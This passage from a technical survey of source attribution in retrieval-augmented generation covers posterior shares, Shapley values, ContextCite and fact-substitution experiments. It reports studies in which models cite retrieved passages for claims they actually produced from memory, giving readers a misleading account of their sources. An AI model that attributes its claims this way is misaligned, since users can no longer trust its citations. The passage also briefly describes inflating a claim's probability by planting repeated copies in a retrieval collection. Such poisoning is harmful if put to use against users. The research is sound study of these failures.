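Training with the full calculation mainly raises the score of H, the passage that yields the answer, and slightly lowers the score of G. The cut-off removes H, so training raises G's score instead, because G is the better of the two remaining passages.

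Cao and colleagues' system, JSA-RAG, also has a guide that is given the answer. The guide proposes a passage, and the system calculates the passage's weight times its likelihood, divided by the guide's probability for it. If this ratio is at least as high as that of the last accepted passage, the system accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old one. The system then trains all three components on the accepted passages as if they were human labels.

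Over many proposals, this procedure selects passages in proportion to their posterior shares. In the museum example, it would select D 53% of the time and E 47%. It therefore estimates the same shares that RAG-Sequence calculates, and it depends on the scale of the retrieval scores in the same way.

These results are for two question sets, with Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, generating the answers. Neither set had suitable passage labels, so GPT-4o chose the right passage for each question from a list of 100.

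| | Retriever before joint training | Top-K sum | Hindsight-style | JSA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: right passage first | 26.25% | 27.58% | 26.95% | 29.23% |
| Natural Questions: exact matches | | 50.52% | 49.03% | 51.05% |
| TriviaQA: right passage first | 33.33% | 36.01% | 36.81% | 37.39% |
| TriviaQA: exact matches | | 72.82% | 72.26% | 75.23% |

JSA-RAG comes first in every row, but the plain top-K sum also improved the retriever on both sets, so the sum's bias did not stop the retriever from learning. On TriviaQA, the system found the right passage more often with Hindsight-style training than with the top-K sum, but gave slightly fewer correct answers. The differences are under one point, but they show that better retrieval does not always come with better answers, even when a system trains both at once.

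JSA-RAG only partly avoids the cut-off. To keep the calculation manageable, Cao and colleagues compute the probabilities over the combined top-ten lists of the guide and the ordinary retriever, which contain at most 20 passages. A passage on neither list has no influence on the step.

### Relevance and usefulness in recent models

Most current systems do not train the retriever and generator together, so their retrieval scores are not trained to reflect how useful a passage is to the answer. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how well the scores predict usefulness. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answer 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, once with no passages and once with the top two in a single prompt. They measured the passages' usefulness as the improvement in the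 answer's F1 score.

The top passage's retrieval score had a rank correlation of only 0.13 to 0.16 with usefulness, depending on the retriever, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without any passages. It answered wrongly when given a relevant passage about a player who had won the award a record six times, because the extract left out the player's name.

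This finding applies only indirectly to RAG-Sequence, because the correlation was calculated across different questions, whereas retrieval weights compare passages for the same question. The finding does suggest that a high retrieval score is weak evidence that retrieval helped at all. The weights don't provide even that evidence, because they sum to 1 however poor the passages are.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared rankings of passages retrieved for the same question. They gave four models one passage at a time and counted a passage as useful if the model answered correctly with it but not without it. They then scored several ways of ranking the top 20 passages, using a measure that reaches 100 when all the useful passages come first. Across six datasets, the retriever's order scored between 51 and 52, while ranking by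 per-passage likelihood scored between 61 and 64. The likelihood here was the probability, given each passage, of a draft answer the model had written after reading all 20.

So of the two factors in a posterior share, the likelihood is the better guide to usefulness, though on MS MARCO questions it ranked passages worse than the retriever did for three of the four models. When the two smaller models read the top five passages together, ranking by likelihood improved their overall answer accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues did not test the product of weight and likelihood, so their results do not show how well the posterior share would rank the passages.

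They also found that useful passages differ from model to model. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 74.6% of questions correctly with the retrieved passages that were useful to it, but only 55.0% with those that were useful to Llama 3.1. Part of this gap follows from the definition of usefulness. If Llama already answers a question correctly, no passage counts as useful to it, so Qwen gets no help with that question. But the models also seem to differ in how well they can use the same evidence. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence were useful to a given model, and the useful ones tended to have wording that was more predictable to that model. A retriever that scores passages without running the generator cannot take these differences into account. BERAG's learned weights could reflect them, because the generator helps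 to compute those weights.

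## Answers that draw on several passages, duplicates and long answers

RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer from each passage separately, then adds up the results. This suits a question such as when the bridge opened, because a single passage can state the year. It works less well when the answer needs two passages, when passages are repeated, or when the answer is long. Better retrieval scores would not solve these problems.

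### Two passages that only work together

Suppose someone asks how many years passed between the opening of a town's railway station and the opening of its bridge. One passage says the station opened in 1894, another says the bridge opened in 1932, and a third describes the weekly market. The answer is 38. A generator that reads both useful passages in one prompt gives "38" a probability of 0.85. If the prompt contains only one of them, the generator has to guess the other date, and the probability falls to 0.1.

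| Passage | w(z) | l(z) for "38" | w(z)l(z) | Posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.526 |
| Bridge | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.421 |
| Market | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.095 | 1 |

The system will probably give another answer. A wrong number with a probability of 0.3 under the bridge passage would score 0.12 from that passage alone. Changing the weights cannot raise the score of "38" above 0.1, because 0.1 is the largest value in the weighted average.

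The shares of 53% and 42% are close to the retrieval weights, although they look like sensible credit for two sources. Removing the station passage would lower the probability of "38" only from 0.095 to 0.09. The shares are accurate for this system, which made little use of either passage, but they cannot show what the passages contribute together. Suppose the probability with no passage is 0.05. In a single prompt, adding the station passage then raises the probability by 0.05 if the bridge passage is absent and by 0.75 if it is present. The sum has no term for the difference of 0.70, which comes from having both passages together.

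Support is also hard to assign, since neither passage implies "38" by itself. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) describes this problem in software that checks retrieved passages one at a time. One test question asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. A paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a paragraph about Temple gives the position. Because the claim in such questions depends on both paragraphs, an entailment model, which judges whether a text implies a claim, could not reliably pick out the one containing the answer, even when it was given the answer.

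The retriever has a related problem. The question names the film but not Temple, so it matches the film paragraph better than the Temple paragraph, which contains the answer. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) points out that a retriever that scores passages independently can easily miss evidence that is relevant only through its connection to other evidence.

A generator might still guess correctly from Temple's biography alone, because the question asks for a government position and the biography mentions one. A per-passage system can answer some two-step questions this way. The biography then gets most of the credit. That accurately reflects what the system used, but the reader still lacks the paragraph that links Temple to the film.

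### Duplicate passages

Suppose the retriever returns two identical copies of a newspaper report, each with a weight of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.9, and one other passage with a weight of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.1. The answer's probability is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.74. Each copy has a share of 48.6%, and the other passage has 2.7%.

Removing one copy lowers the probability only to 0.633 because the other copy remains, while removing both lowers it to 0.1. A test that removes one passage at a time would therefore badly underestimate the report's contribution. The shares are more helpful if the reader recognises the copies and adds their shares. The removal formula also works for groups. The copies have a combined share of 97.3% and weight of 80%, which gives the correct probability of 0.1 without them.

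Copies also make the answer more probable. One copy would have given a probability of 0.633, so the second raised it by 0.107 without adding any information. Ten copies with the same retrieval score would raise it to 0.862, and each would have a share of only about 10%. Someone who can add text to the collection can therefore make a claim more probable as an answer by repeating it, while making each copy look less important.

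Software can find exact copies easily, but paraphrases are harder to spot. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Koopman (2026) notes that the same useful content may appear in different words in several retrieved documents. In *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-Document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization*, Ni, Gardner and Dasigi (2021) checked 50 questions from IIRC, a dataset whose questions draw on linked Wikipedia articles. For more than half of them, the article that annotators had marked contained the same information in another, unmarked sentence. For a question about who won the famous duel at Weehawken, the annotators marked a sentence in the article on Alexander Hamilton, but another sentence there and one in the article on Aaron Burr answer it equally well.

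### Long answers

The likelihood of an answer is a product over its tokens, so small differences between passages compound. Suppose one passage makes every token about 10.5% more probable than another does, for example 0.553 instead of 0.5. This is a difference of 0.1 in natural log probability, or 0.1 nats, per token. If the two passages have equal retrieval weights, their shares change with answer length as follows.

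| Tokens in the answer | Likelihood ratio | Share of the favoured passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

Retrieval weights do little to limit this. Even with a weight of 0.05 against the other passage's 0.95, the favoured passage would have an 89% share after 50 tokens.

The difference may reflect wording rather than evidence. Suppose a 50-token answer contains one date, which takes up one token. Passage P states the date and gives that token a probability of 0.9, while passage Q doesn't mention it and gives it 0.01, so the date is 90 times more probable under P. If Q's style is closer to the answer's, each of the other 49 tokens might have a log-probability 0.1 nats higher under Q, which makes them together 134 times more probable under Q. If the two passages are weighted equally, Q then gets a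 60% share of the answer even though it doesn't contain the date.

The arithmetic is correct if one passage produced the whole answer, because every token, even one that carries no facts, is then evidence about which passage it was. Someone checking only the date can instead compare the probability of the date token under each passage, which is clearly highest for P. Averaging the log-likelihood over the answer's length would also prevent extreme shares, but the shares would no longer be fractions of the answer's actual probability.

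The false certainty caused by Fast Decoding's missing terms is also worse for long answers. Two searches are less likely to produce the same 50-token text than the same short answer, such as a year, so a long answer will often have only one remaining term, which then gets a share of 100%.

### Choosing a passage for every token

RAG-Token draws a new passage before each token, so it doesn't assume that one passage produced the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues compared the two formulas on writing quiz clues in the style of *Jeopardy!*. BLEU-1 measures how many words a clue shares with a reference clue, and Q-BLEU-1 gives extra weight to matching names and agrees better with human judgements.

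| | BLEU-1 | Q-BLEU-1 | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 15.1 | 19.7 | 32.4% |
| RAG-Token | 17.3 | 22.2 | 46.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 14.7 | 21.4 | 53.8% |

RAG-Token's clues scored 2.6 points higher than RAG-Sequence's on BLEU-1, but only 0.8 points higher on Q-BLEU-1. Lewis and colleagues suggest that RAG-Token does better because it can combine content from several documents in one clue. Output length does not seem to explain the difference, since RAG-Sequence scored higher on full-sentence answers to MS MARCO questions, with a BLEU-1 of 44.2 against 41.5. RAG-Sequence's clues were also more varied. Human judges compared RAG-Token's clues with BART's, but not with RAG-Sequence's.

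When Lewis and colleagues replaced the trained retriever with BM25, RAG-Sequence's BLEU-1 score on the development set fell from 15.3 to 11.1, while RAG-Token's fell only from 17.9 to 17.5. Two explanations fit these scores. RAG-Sequence may lose more because it needs one passage that suits the entire clue, or RAG-Token may rely more on the generator's memory, which would make its source shares less useful.

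Drawing a passage for every token helps if the system writes out its working, but not if the answer is just "38", a single token to which both formulas give a probability of 0.095. Suppose the working includes both years, and each year has a probability of 0.9 under the passage that states it and 0.01 under the others. Suppose also that "38" has a probability of 0.9 in every run once both years are in the partial answer. Ignoring the connecting words, RAG-Token gives this answer a probability of 0.455 × 0.366 × 0.9, or about 0.15. RAG-Sequence gives it only 0.007, because in every run at least one of the years has a probability of just 0.01.

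The token shares correctly attribute 99% of "1894" to the station passage and 98% of "1932" to the bridge passage. For "38", however, they equal the retrieval weights, so the market passage gets 10%. The shares do not show that this final token depended on the years already written. With RAG-Token, therefore, there is no longer a single share for a whole answer, and the runs are no longer isolated from each other.

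### Summing over sets of passages

Another fix is to sum over sets of passages, giving the generator each set in one prompt. Suppose that in the station example, the station and bridge pair has a weight of 0.4, and each of the two pairs that include the market passage has a weight of 0.3. If the likelihood of "38" is 0.85 given the first pair and 0.1 given each of the others, the total for "38" is 0.40, and the station and bridge pair contributes 85% of it.

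Ni and colleagues trained such a system. It estimates how likely each document is to be relevant, takes at most one snippet from each selected document, and multiplies the probabilities to get the probability of the set. A reading model then answers from the combined snippets. During training, the system sums over a few top-ranked sets, which lets it learn from evidence that annotators overlooked.

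On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia paragraphs, training with the sum raised the answers' F1 score from 67.1 to 71.2. An earlier adaptation of RAG had scored 63.9. But the F1 score for agreement with the marked evidence fell from 63.1 to 60.7, which Ni and colleagues attribute partly to incomplete labels. On IIRC, they found that the system had used unmarked evidence in 24% of 50 questions that it answered correctly only when trained with the sum, compared with 4% of 50 that it answered correctly only when trained without it. They did not test whether the sets' shares identified what an answer relied on.

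Fifty passages form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so a system has to choose a few sets in advance and may leave out the right one. The share also applies to the whole set, so it cannot show how much the station and bridge passages each contributed, because the generator processed them together.

### Shapley values in a single prompt

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide that credit. A passage's Shapley value is how much it raises the answer's probability when the passages are added to the prompt one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the answer's probability with every passage and its probability with none.

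In the station example, either useful passage adds 0.05 if it comes before the other and 0.75 if it comes after, so each has a value of 0.40, the average of the two. The table compares this pair with two duplicates in a single prompt.

| | No passage | Either one alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that need each other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
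| Duplicates | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same whether the reader needs both passages or either one is enough. Measuring the loss from removing one passage distinguishes the two cases, but it would give the duplicates no credit.

In RAG-Sequence, a passage's posterior share is proportional to its Shapley value if removing the passage deletes its term from the sum without rescaling the other weights. The passage then adds w(z)l(z) regardless of the order in which passages are added, so w(z)l(z) is its Shapley value. Computing these values therefore takes only one run per passage. When ten passages share a single prompt, computing exact Shapley values takes a run for each of the 1,024 subsets.

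*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) tests how well Shapley values attribute a response to the retrieved documents in a single prompt. The paper divides the log-probability of the original response among the documents, using models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families with three, seven and eight billion parameters. The test set has 100 questions each from Natural Questions and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, with ten documents per question, five of them relevant.

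For each question, they searched exhaustively for the two, three, four or five documents that most reduced the response's probability when removed together. On Natural Questions, the documents with the highest Shapley values matched 70% to 80% of these, depending on the model and the number of documents. Ranking documents by the effect of removing each one alone matched 52% to 62%. Random choice would match 20% when looking for two documents and 50% when looking for five, so single removals were only about ten points better than chance at finding the top five. Methods that save computation by estimating the Shapley values from 100 subsets did about as well as the full calculation.

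Nematov and colleagues then wrote 20 questions for each of three relationships between documents. The questions were about fictional places and people, so that the models could not answer from memory.

When documents repeated the same information, the one that came first in the prompt got more credit, which Nematov and colleagues call position bias. In their example, about a greeting in a place called Blimpton, the answer used the wording of whichever document came first, and the scores measured the probability of that exact wording. This suggests that the bias may lie more in the generator than in the scores.

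When two documents each supplied a separate part of the answer, the methods correctly identified both. However, Nematov and colleagues warn that the documents' individual scores could not be used to distinguish these complementary documents from duplicates.

The results were worst for synergy, where the model had to connect two documents. One question asked for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document named the actor as Lyra Vael and another gave Vael's salary. Every method gave much more credit to the salary document, regardless of the order of the two documents. The same pattern appeared on average in all three models.

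Nematov and colleagues consider this a failure, because the answer requires both documents. But one document can have a higher Shapley value than another only if it raises the response's probability more when each is used without the other. The models could therefore produce much of the response from the salary document alone, which contains both the name and the figure. The scores may accurately measure what made the response probable, but they are a poor guide to the evidence a reader needs to check it.

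*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to split the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. A group's score for a point is the highest score of any source in it, so adding a duplicate doesn't raise the group's score, and the two copies divide the credit. The method measures support as judged by a language model and does not test whether the answer relied on the source. It also cannot credit two sources that support a point only in combination, unless the model splits that point into smaller ones.

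### Accuracy with separate and joint reading

Joint reading has often been more accurate than separate reading, even on questions that one passage can usually answer. Sachan and colleagues found this with both their smaller and larger models. With the larger models, the joint version gave 51.4% exact matches on Natural Questions, compared with 48.1% for separate reading, and 68.3% on TriviaQA, compared with 59.6%. The joint version's accuracy also rose when it received more passages.

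On HotpotQA, *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (2020) reports 51.2% exact matches for the adapted version of RAG and 61.7% for a joint reader. Model size probably explains part of this gap, since RAG's generator was about half as large as the joint reader.

BERAG is the main counterexample, because it outscored concatenation on two visual question sets in which each question has a single marked source. Chen and colleagues conclude from its results on slide presentations that BERAG can also combine evidence from several slides. But in both correct multi-slide answers they show, the weights settled on one slide that contained the whole answer.

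A model may not connect passages even when they are in the same prompt. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) used questions from MuSiQue, another multi-step set, and varied where the two documents needed for each answer appeared in the prompt. An eight-billion-parameter Ministral model answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both documents were near the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one document in each position, it answered 21.5% correctly, close to the result for the worse position.

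Concatenation is still the better choice when answers often depend on several documents, since separate runs can't combine facts from different documents unless the system writes out intermediate facts. When one document usually contains the whole answer, separate runs take little compute and show exactly how much each passage contributes to the answer's probability, though the answers may be less accurate. A developer can also generate the answer from a joint prompt and use separate runs to check it. In the station example, "38" has a probability of 0.85 in the joint prompt and no more than 0.1 under any single passage, which shows that the answer depends on a combination of passages. Finding the right pair among ten passages would take up to 45 more runs.

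## The view that only changing the passages shows reliance

On the strictest view, only an experiment that changes the passages can establish reliance, because reliance concerns what the generator would have done with different passages. This holds whether the system marginalises or puts all the passages into one prompt. Posterior shares come from runs on unaltered passages, so they cannot show how the generator would have responded to altered ones.

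RAG-Sequence is a partial exception to this view. It already runs the generator on each passage without the others, so the removal formula can predict the effect of dropping a passage from the sum. But finding out what the generator would have written if the newspaper report on the bridge had given another year would take a new run.

### Removing text from a prompt

Most tests of reliance delete parts of a single prompt. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes one passage or sentence at a time and measures how much the log-probability of the original response falls. It takes one run per deletion but gives duplicates no credit. Shapley values solve this problem but require many more runs.

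Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to need fewer runs. It keeps or deletes each sentence at random with equal probability, records the probability of the original response, and repeats this, typically 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from the sentences that were present. Each sentence's weight in this model is its score, and the fitting method sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences because the response depended on only a few of them. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a text, ContextCite gave them the highest score more than 95% of the time.

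Deletion can also change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The method can miss indirect reliance too. If a response gives someone's birth year and then their age, the age follows from text the model has already written, so the passage with the birth year may get no credit for the age.

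*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARC-JSD, which deletes one sentence at a time. At every token of the response, it compares the model's probabilities with and without the sentence for all possible next tokens, not just the one that appears in the response. It measures the difference as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum, then adds up the divergences over the response. The method treats the sentence with the highest total as the source.

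If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues would rather report that no passage was used than name the most likely one. This warning is useful, but uniformly low scores can also mean that two sentences both contain the answer.

### Reading the model's internals

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that removes the passages only once, all together. MIRAGE finds the answer tokens where the passages shift the model's next-token probabilities most. For each of these, it looks up the token that would have been most probable without the passages. It then uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find the words in the passages that most influence the gap in probability between that token and the one in the answer. It cites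 the passages containing those words.

MIRAGE can also return no source. In one example, a model answering a question about library alarms wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The model cited a passage about using a code to silence an alarm that has already gone off, and an entailment checker also chose that passage, but MIRAGE cited nothing.

By default, however, MIRAGE compares each token's shift with the average for the same answer, so some tokens can stand out even when the model wrote the answer largely from memory. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to the model's numerical inputs. Replacing a date in the passage is a much larger change, and someone who holds the strict view would want to make it and see the result.

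### Replacing a fact

Deleting a passage removes support for an answer without offering an alternative, whereas replacing a fact in the passage gives the generator a false alternative and shows whether its answer changes to match.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed this method for models that read a single passage. In their example, they replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". Their "memorization ratio" is the number of times the model gives the original answer, divided by the number of times it gives either the original or the substituted answer. For generators trained on Natural Questions, the ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

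Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, ran the same kind of test on RAG-Sequence itself, using the released model for Natural Questions. They took questions the model had answered correctly with a name, date, number or place, and replaced the answer in every retrieved passage with another of the same type. They edited the passages after retrieval, so the list of passages stayed the same. They also tested Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each passage separately but draws on all of them together as it writes the answer.

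| After the edit, with five passages | RAG-Sequence | Fusion-in-Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| Substituted answer | 63.7% | 53.1% |
| Some other answer | 24.7% | 44.2% |
| Memorization ratio | 15.3% | 4.8% |

Chen, Zhang and Choi take the ratios to suggest that reading passages together, without marginalising, discourages answers from memory. The other rows are mixed evidence for this, since Fusion-in-Decoder repeated the original answer less often but RAG-Sequence adopted the false one more often. The two systems also used different generators and were tested on different subsets of questions. Fusion-in-Decoder's retriever found the answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 62.5% for RAG-Sequence's.

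This is the most direct evidence available for RAG-Sequence, and it is fairly encouraging. When all the passages agreed on a false answer, the system gave that answer almost two-thirds of the time. But the experiment changed every passage at once and recorded only the answers, so it cannot show whether passages with large shares mattered more than those with small ones.

### How often cited claims come from memory

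Abbas and colleagues applied fact substitution to cited answers from six more recent models. Each model received a question and five retrieved passages in one prompt and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then chose a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false value in the passages, and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither value and most that gave both.

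These are the results for 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
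| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

Most claims followed the passages, even when the claims were absurd. For example, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. When a model answered from memory, it usually cited a passage anyway. After the researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, the same model gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two passages. The four largest models cited passages for claims from memory about as often as for other claims, so a reader could infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it had a citation.

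The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For the seven-billion-parameter model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was off by two to five years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. A model that rejects an impossible date is behaving sensibly, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. The prompt also affected the rate, which rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four.

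The largest Qwen model often flagged the manipulation. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates in the passages seemed too high. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave both values and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

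An early version of the experiment exaggerated the problem. The researchers had edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still show the true year above a text that now gave 2029. A model that took the year from the title was then counted as answering from memory. People found the mistake when they checked 97 of the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18, and unedited titles caused 15 of those disagreements. Correcting the mistake and dropping questions that contained the value cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Anyone who repeats the experiment on RAG-Sequence could make the same mistake, because its generator reads each passage's title before the text.

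In a second check, three people judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. But the method covers only numerical facts, and the largest of the six models has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. On two other sets of questions, fewer than a quarter of the answers contained a usable number, and the researchers found only seven claims from memory.

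### Detecting memory without an edit

Editing passages and asking again is slow, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether any of ten faster methods could pick out the claims that came from memory. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models for four of the methods.

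| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Compare the disputed token with and without passages | 0.788 |
| Make the same comparison over the whole text (ConSens) | 0.699 |
| Leave-one-out, largest drop for any passage | 0.613 |
| Entailment checker | 0.514 |

Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it scored 0.507 with 64 deletions per claim. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible value at once, so the model never has to choose between its memory and the text.

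They argue that the entailment checker failed because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, but it doesn't fit the experiment, where the passages no longer agreed with the model's memory. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 cases where the model answered from memory, and in 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker therefore failed mainly because it overlooked changed numbers, as three other entailment models did.

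The best method has a more basic limitation because it measures what the model already knew. The seven-billion-parameter model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it adopted the false value for 191 of those once the passages contained it. Among these 220 claims, the method's AUROC was only 0.651. The method was also too inaccurate to use for warnings. On every model, more than half of the claims it flagged had come from the passages, however few it flagged.

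Comparing a passage's likelihood with the no-passage baseline for RAG-Sequence has the same limitation, because it applies the same method to a whole answer.

### What makes a model cite

Changing the passages can also test citations directly. Wallat and colleagues took statements that a commercial model had already written and added them to other retrieved documents. The model then cited 12% of the documents chosen at random and 57% of those it had marked as relevant but had not cited. None of these documents could have been the source of the original statement.

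Van Dort and Heuss found that citing depends heavily on names shared by the document and the question, and they located part of the mechanism. They ran the same question about the capital of Uganda twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to switch the citation on or off.

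Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the parts of the model involved. Multiplying their output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Multiplying it by 0.6 removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations, with a slight loss of accuracy. So changing what a model cites can leave its answers largely unchanged. They did not trace how the model arrived at its answers, so the processes behind citing and answering may still overlap.

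RAG-Sequence avoids this fault because it calculates its shares from the same probabilities that it uses to choose the answer, so the shares can't diverge from that calculation as a written citation can. A passage may still receive a share for information that the generator learned in training.

### A test of posterior shares

Except for Chen, Zhang and Choi's tests of RAG-Sequence and the work on single passages, these experiments used systems that read several passages together. Their figures do not apply directly to a system that reads one passage per run and weights the results. Abbas and colleagues' closest test used only one retrieved passage, and 9.1% of the seven-billion-parameter model's claims came from memory. However, that model is much larger than RAG-Sequence's generator and was trained differently.

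No published study appears to have edited passages to check whether posterior shares identify the ones an answer relied on. The test would be simple:

1. Take a finished answer and a retrieved passage that contains it, and record the passage's retrieval weight, likelihood and share.
2. Replace the fact with a plausible false one everywhere in that passage, including the title.
3. Keep all the retrieval weights as they were, run the generator on the edited passage, and record the new likelihood of the original answer, l′(z).

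Only one run has changed, so the answer's probability moves by

w(z) × [l′(z) − l(z)]

In the bridge example, suppose we change the opening year in the newspaper report to 1935, and the likelihood of "1932" in that run drops from 0.9 to 0.05. The report's weight is 0.3, so the total for "1932" falls by 0.255, from 0.40 to 0.145. If the likelihood had dropped only to 0.8, the total would have fallen by just 0.03. In both cases, the report's share of the total before the edit was 67.5%.

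Dividing the fall by the original probability gives its relation to the share:

fall / p(y|x) = r(z) × [1 − l′(z)/l(z)]

Editing the report can therefore lower the probability of "1932" by at most the report's share, 67.5%. The factor in brackets is the fraction of that maximum fall that takes place, which is 0.94 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. A passage with a small share cannot have mattered much to the answer's probability in this sense, but one with a large share may or may not have.

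The test also separates the information a generator has memorised from the information it uses to answer. Suppose three passages state that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and a researcher changes the year to 1893 in the first one. Two generators that have memorised the correct date could respond very differently.

| | Generator that keeps to its memory | Generator that follows the passage |
|---|---|---|
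| Weight and share of the first passage | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "1889" with no passage | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of "1889" before the edit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of "1889" after the edit | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Total for "1889" after the edit | 0.87 | 0.42 |

The first three rows are the same for both generators, so neither the share nor the no-passage baseline distinguishes them. The second generator would probably change its answer to "1893", because a likelihood of 0.85 for that year in the edited run would alone contribute 0.51 to its total probability.

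The researcher should measure probabilities as well as answers. After the edit to the newspaper report, "1935" might have a total probability of about 0.26, nearly all of it from the report. "1930" would still have about 0.325, so it would become the answer. Abbas and colleagues' rule would discard this case because the new answer is neither the original year nor the planted one, even though the edit changed the answer.

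The correlation between shares and falls in probability can also mislead. If every edit lowered its passage's likelihood by just 5%, the falls for a given answer would be exactly proportional to the shares, and so perfectly correlated with them, even though the passages had hardly mattered. The factor in brackets is the number to report, because the arithmetic does not fix it in advance. If it is usually close to 1 for passages with large shares, the shares are a good guide to reliance on the stated fact. If it is often close to 0, they mostly reflect the model's memory or other clues in the passages.

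Some edits would lower the likelihood of the original answer merely by making the text unusual. Longpre and colleagues' experiments suggest a control, which is to replace a name with another name for the same person, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The likelihood may change a little because of the new wording, and the researcher can compare that change with the effect of a false name. Changing dates by only a few years would reduce the risk that the generator rejects the new value as impossible.

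Fact substitution cannot test a passage that does not contain the fact. The passage about repainting the Eiffel Tower had a 60% share for "1889", but it contains no opening date to replace. The researcher could instead blank out the whole passage while keeping its weight. The total would then fall by what the passage adds to the no-passage baseline, which is zero for the repainting passage.

### Why separate runs make the test cleaner

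If three passages in a shared prompt give the same year, changing it in one makes that passage conflict with the other two. If the model still gives the original year, the edited passage may have had no effect, the other two may have outweighed it, or the answer may have come from the model's memory. Chen, Zhang and Choi found that when passages conflict, models tend to give the answer that matches what they have memorised. In RAG-Sequence, the run on the edited passage contains no other passage. If the original year keeps a high probability in that run, it must come from the generator's memory or from something else in the same passage.

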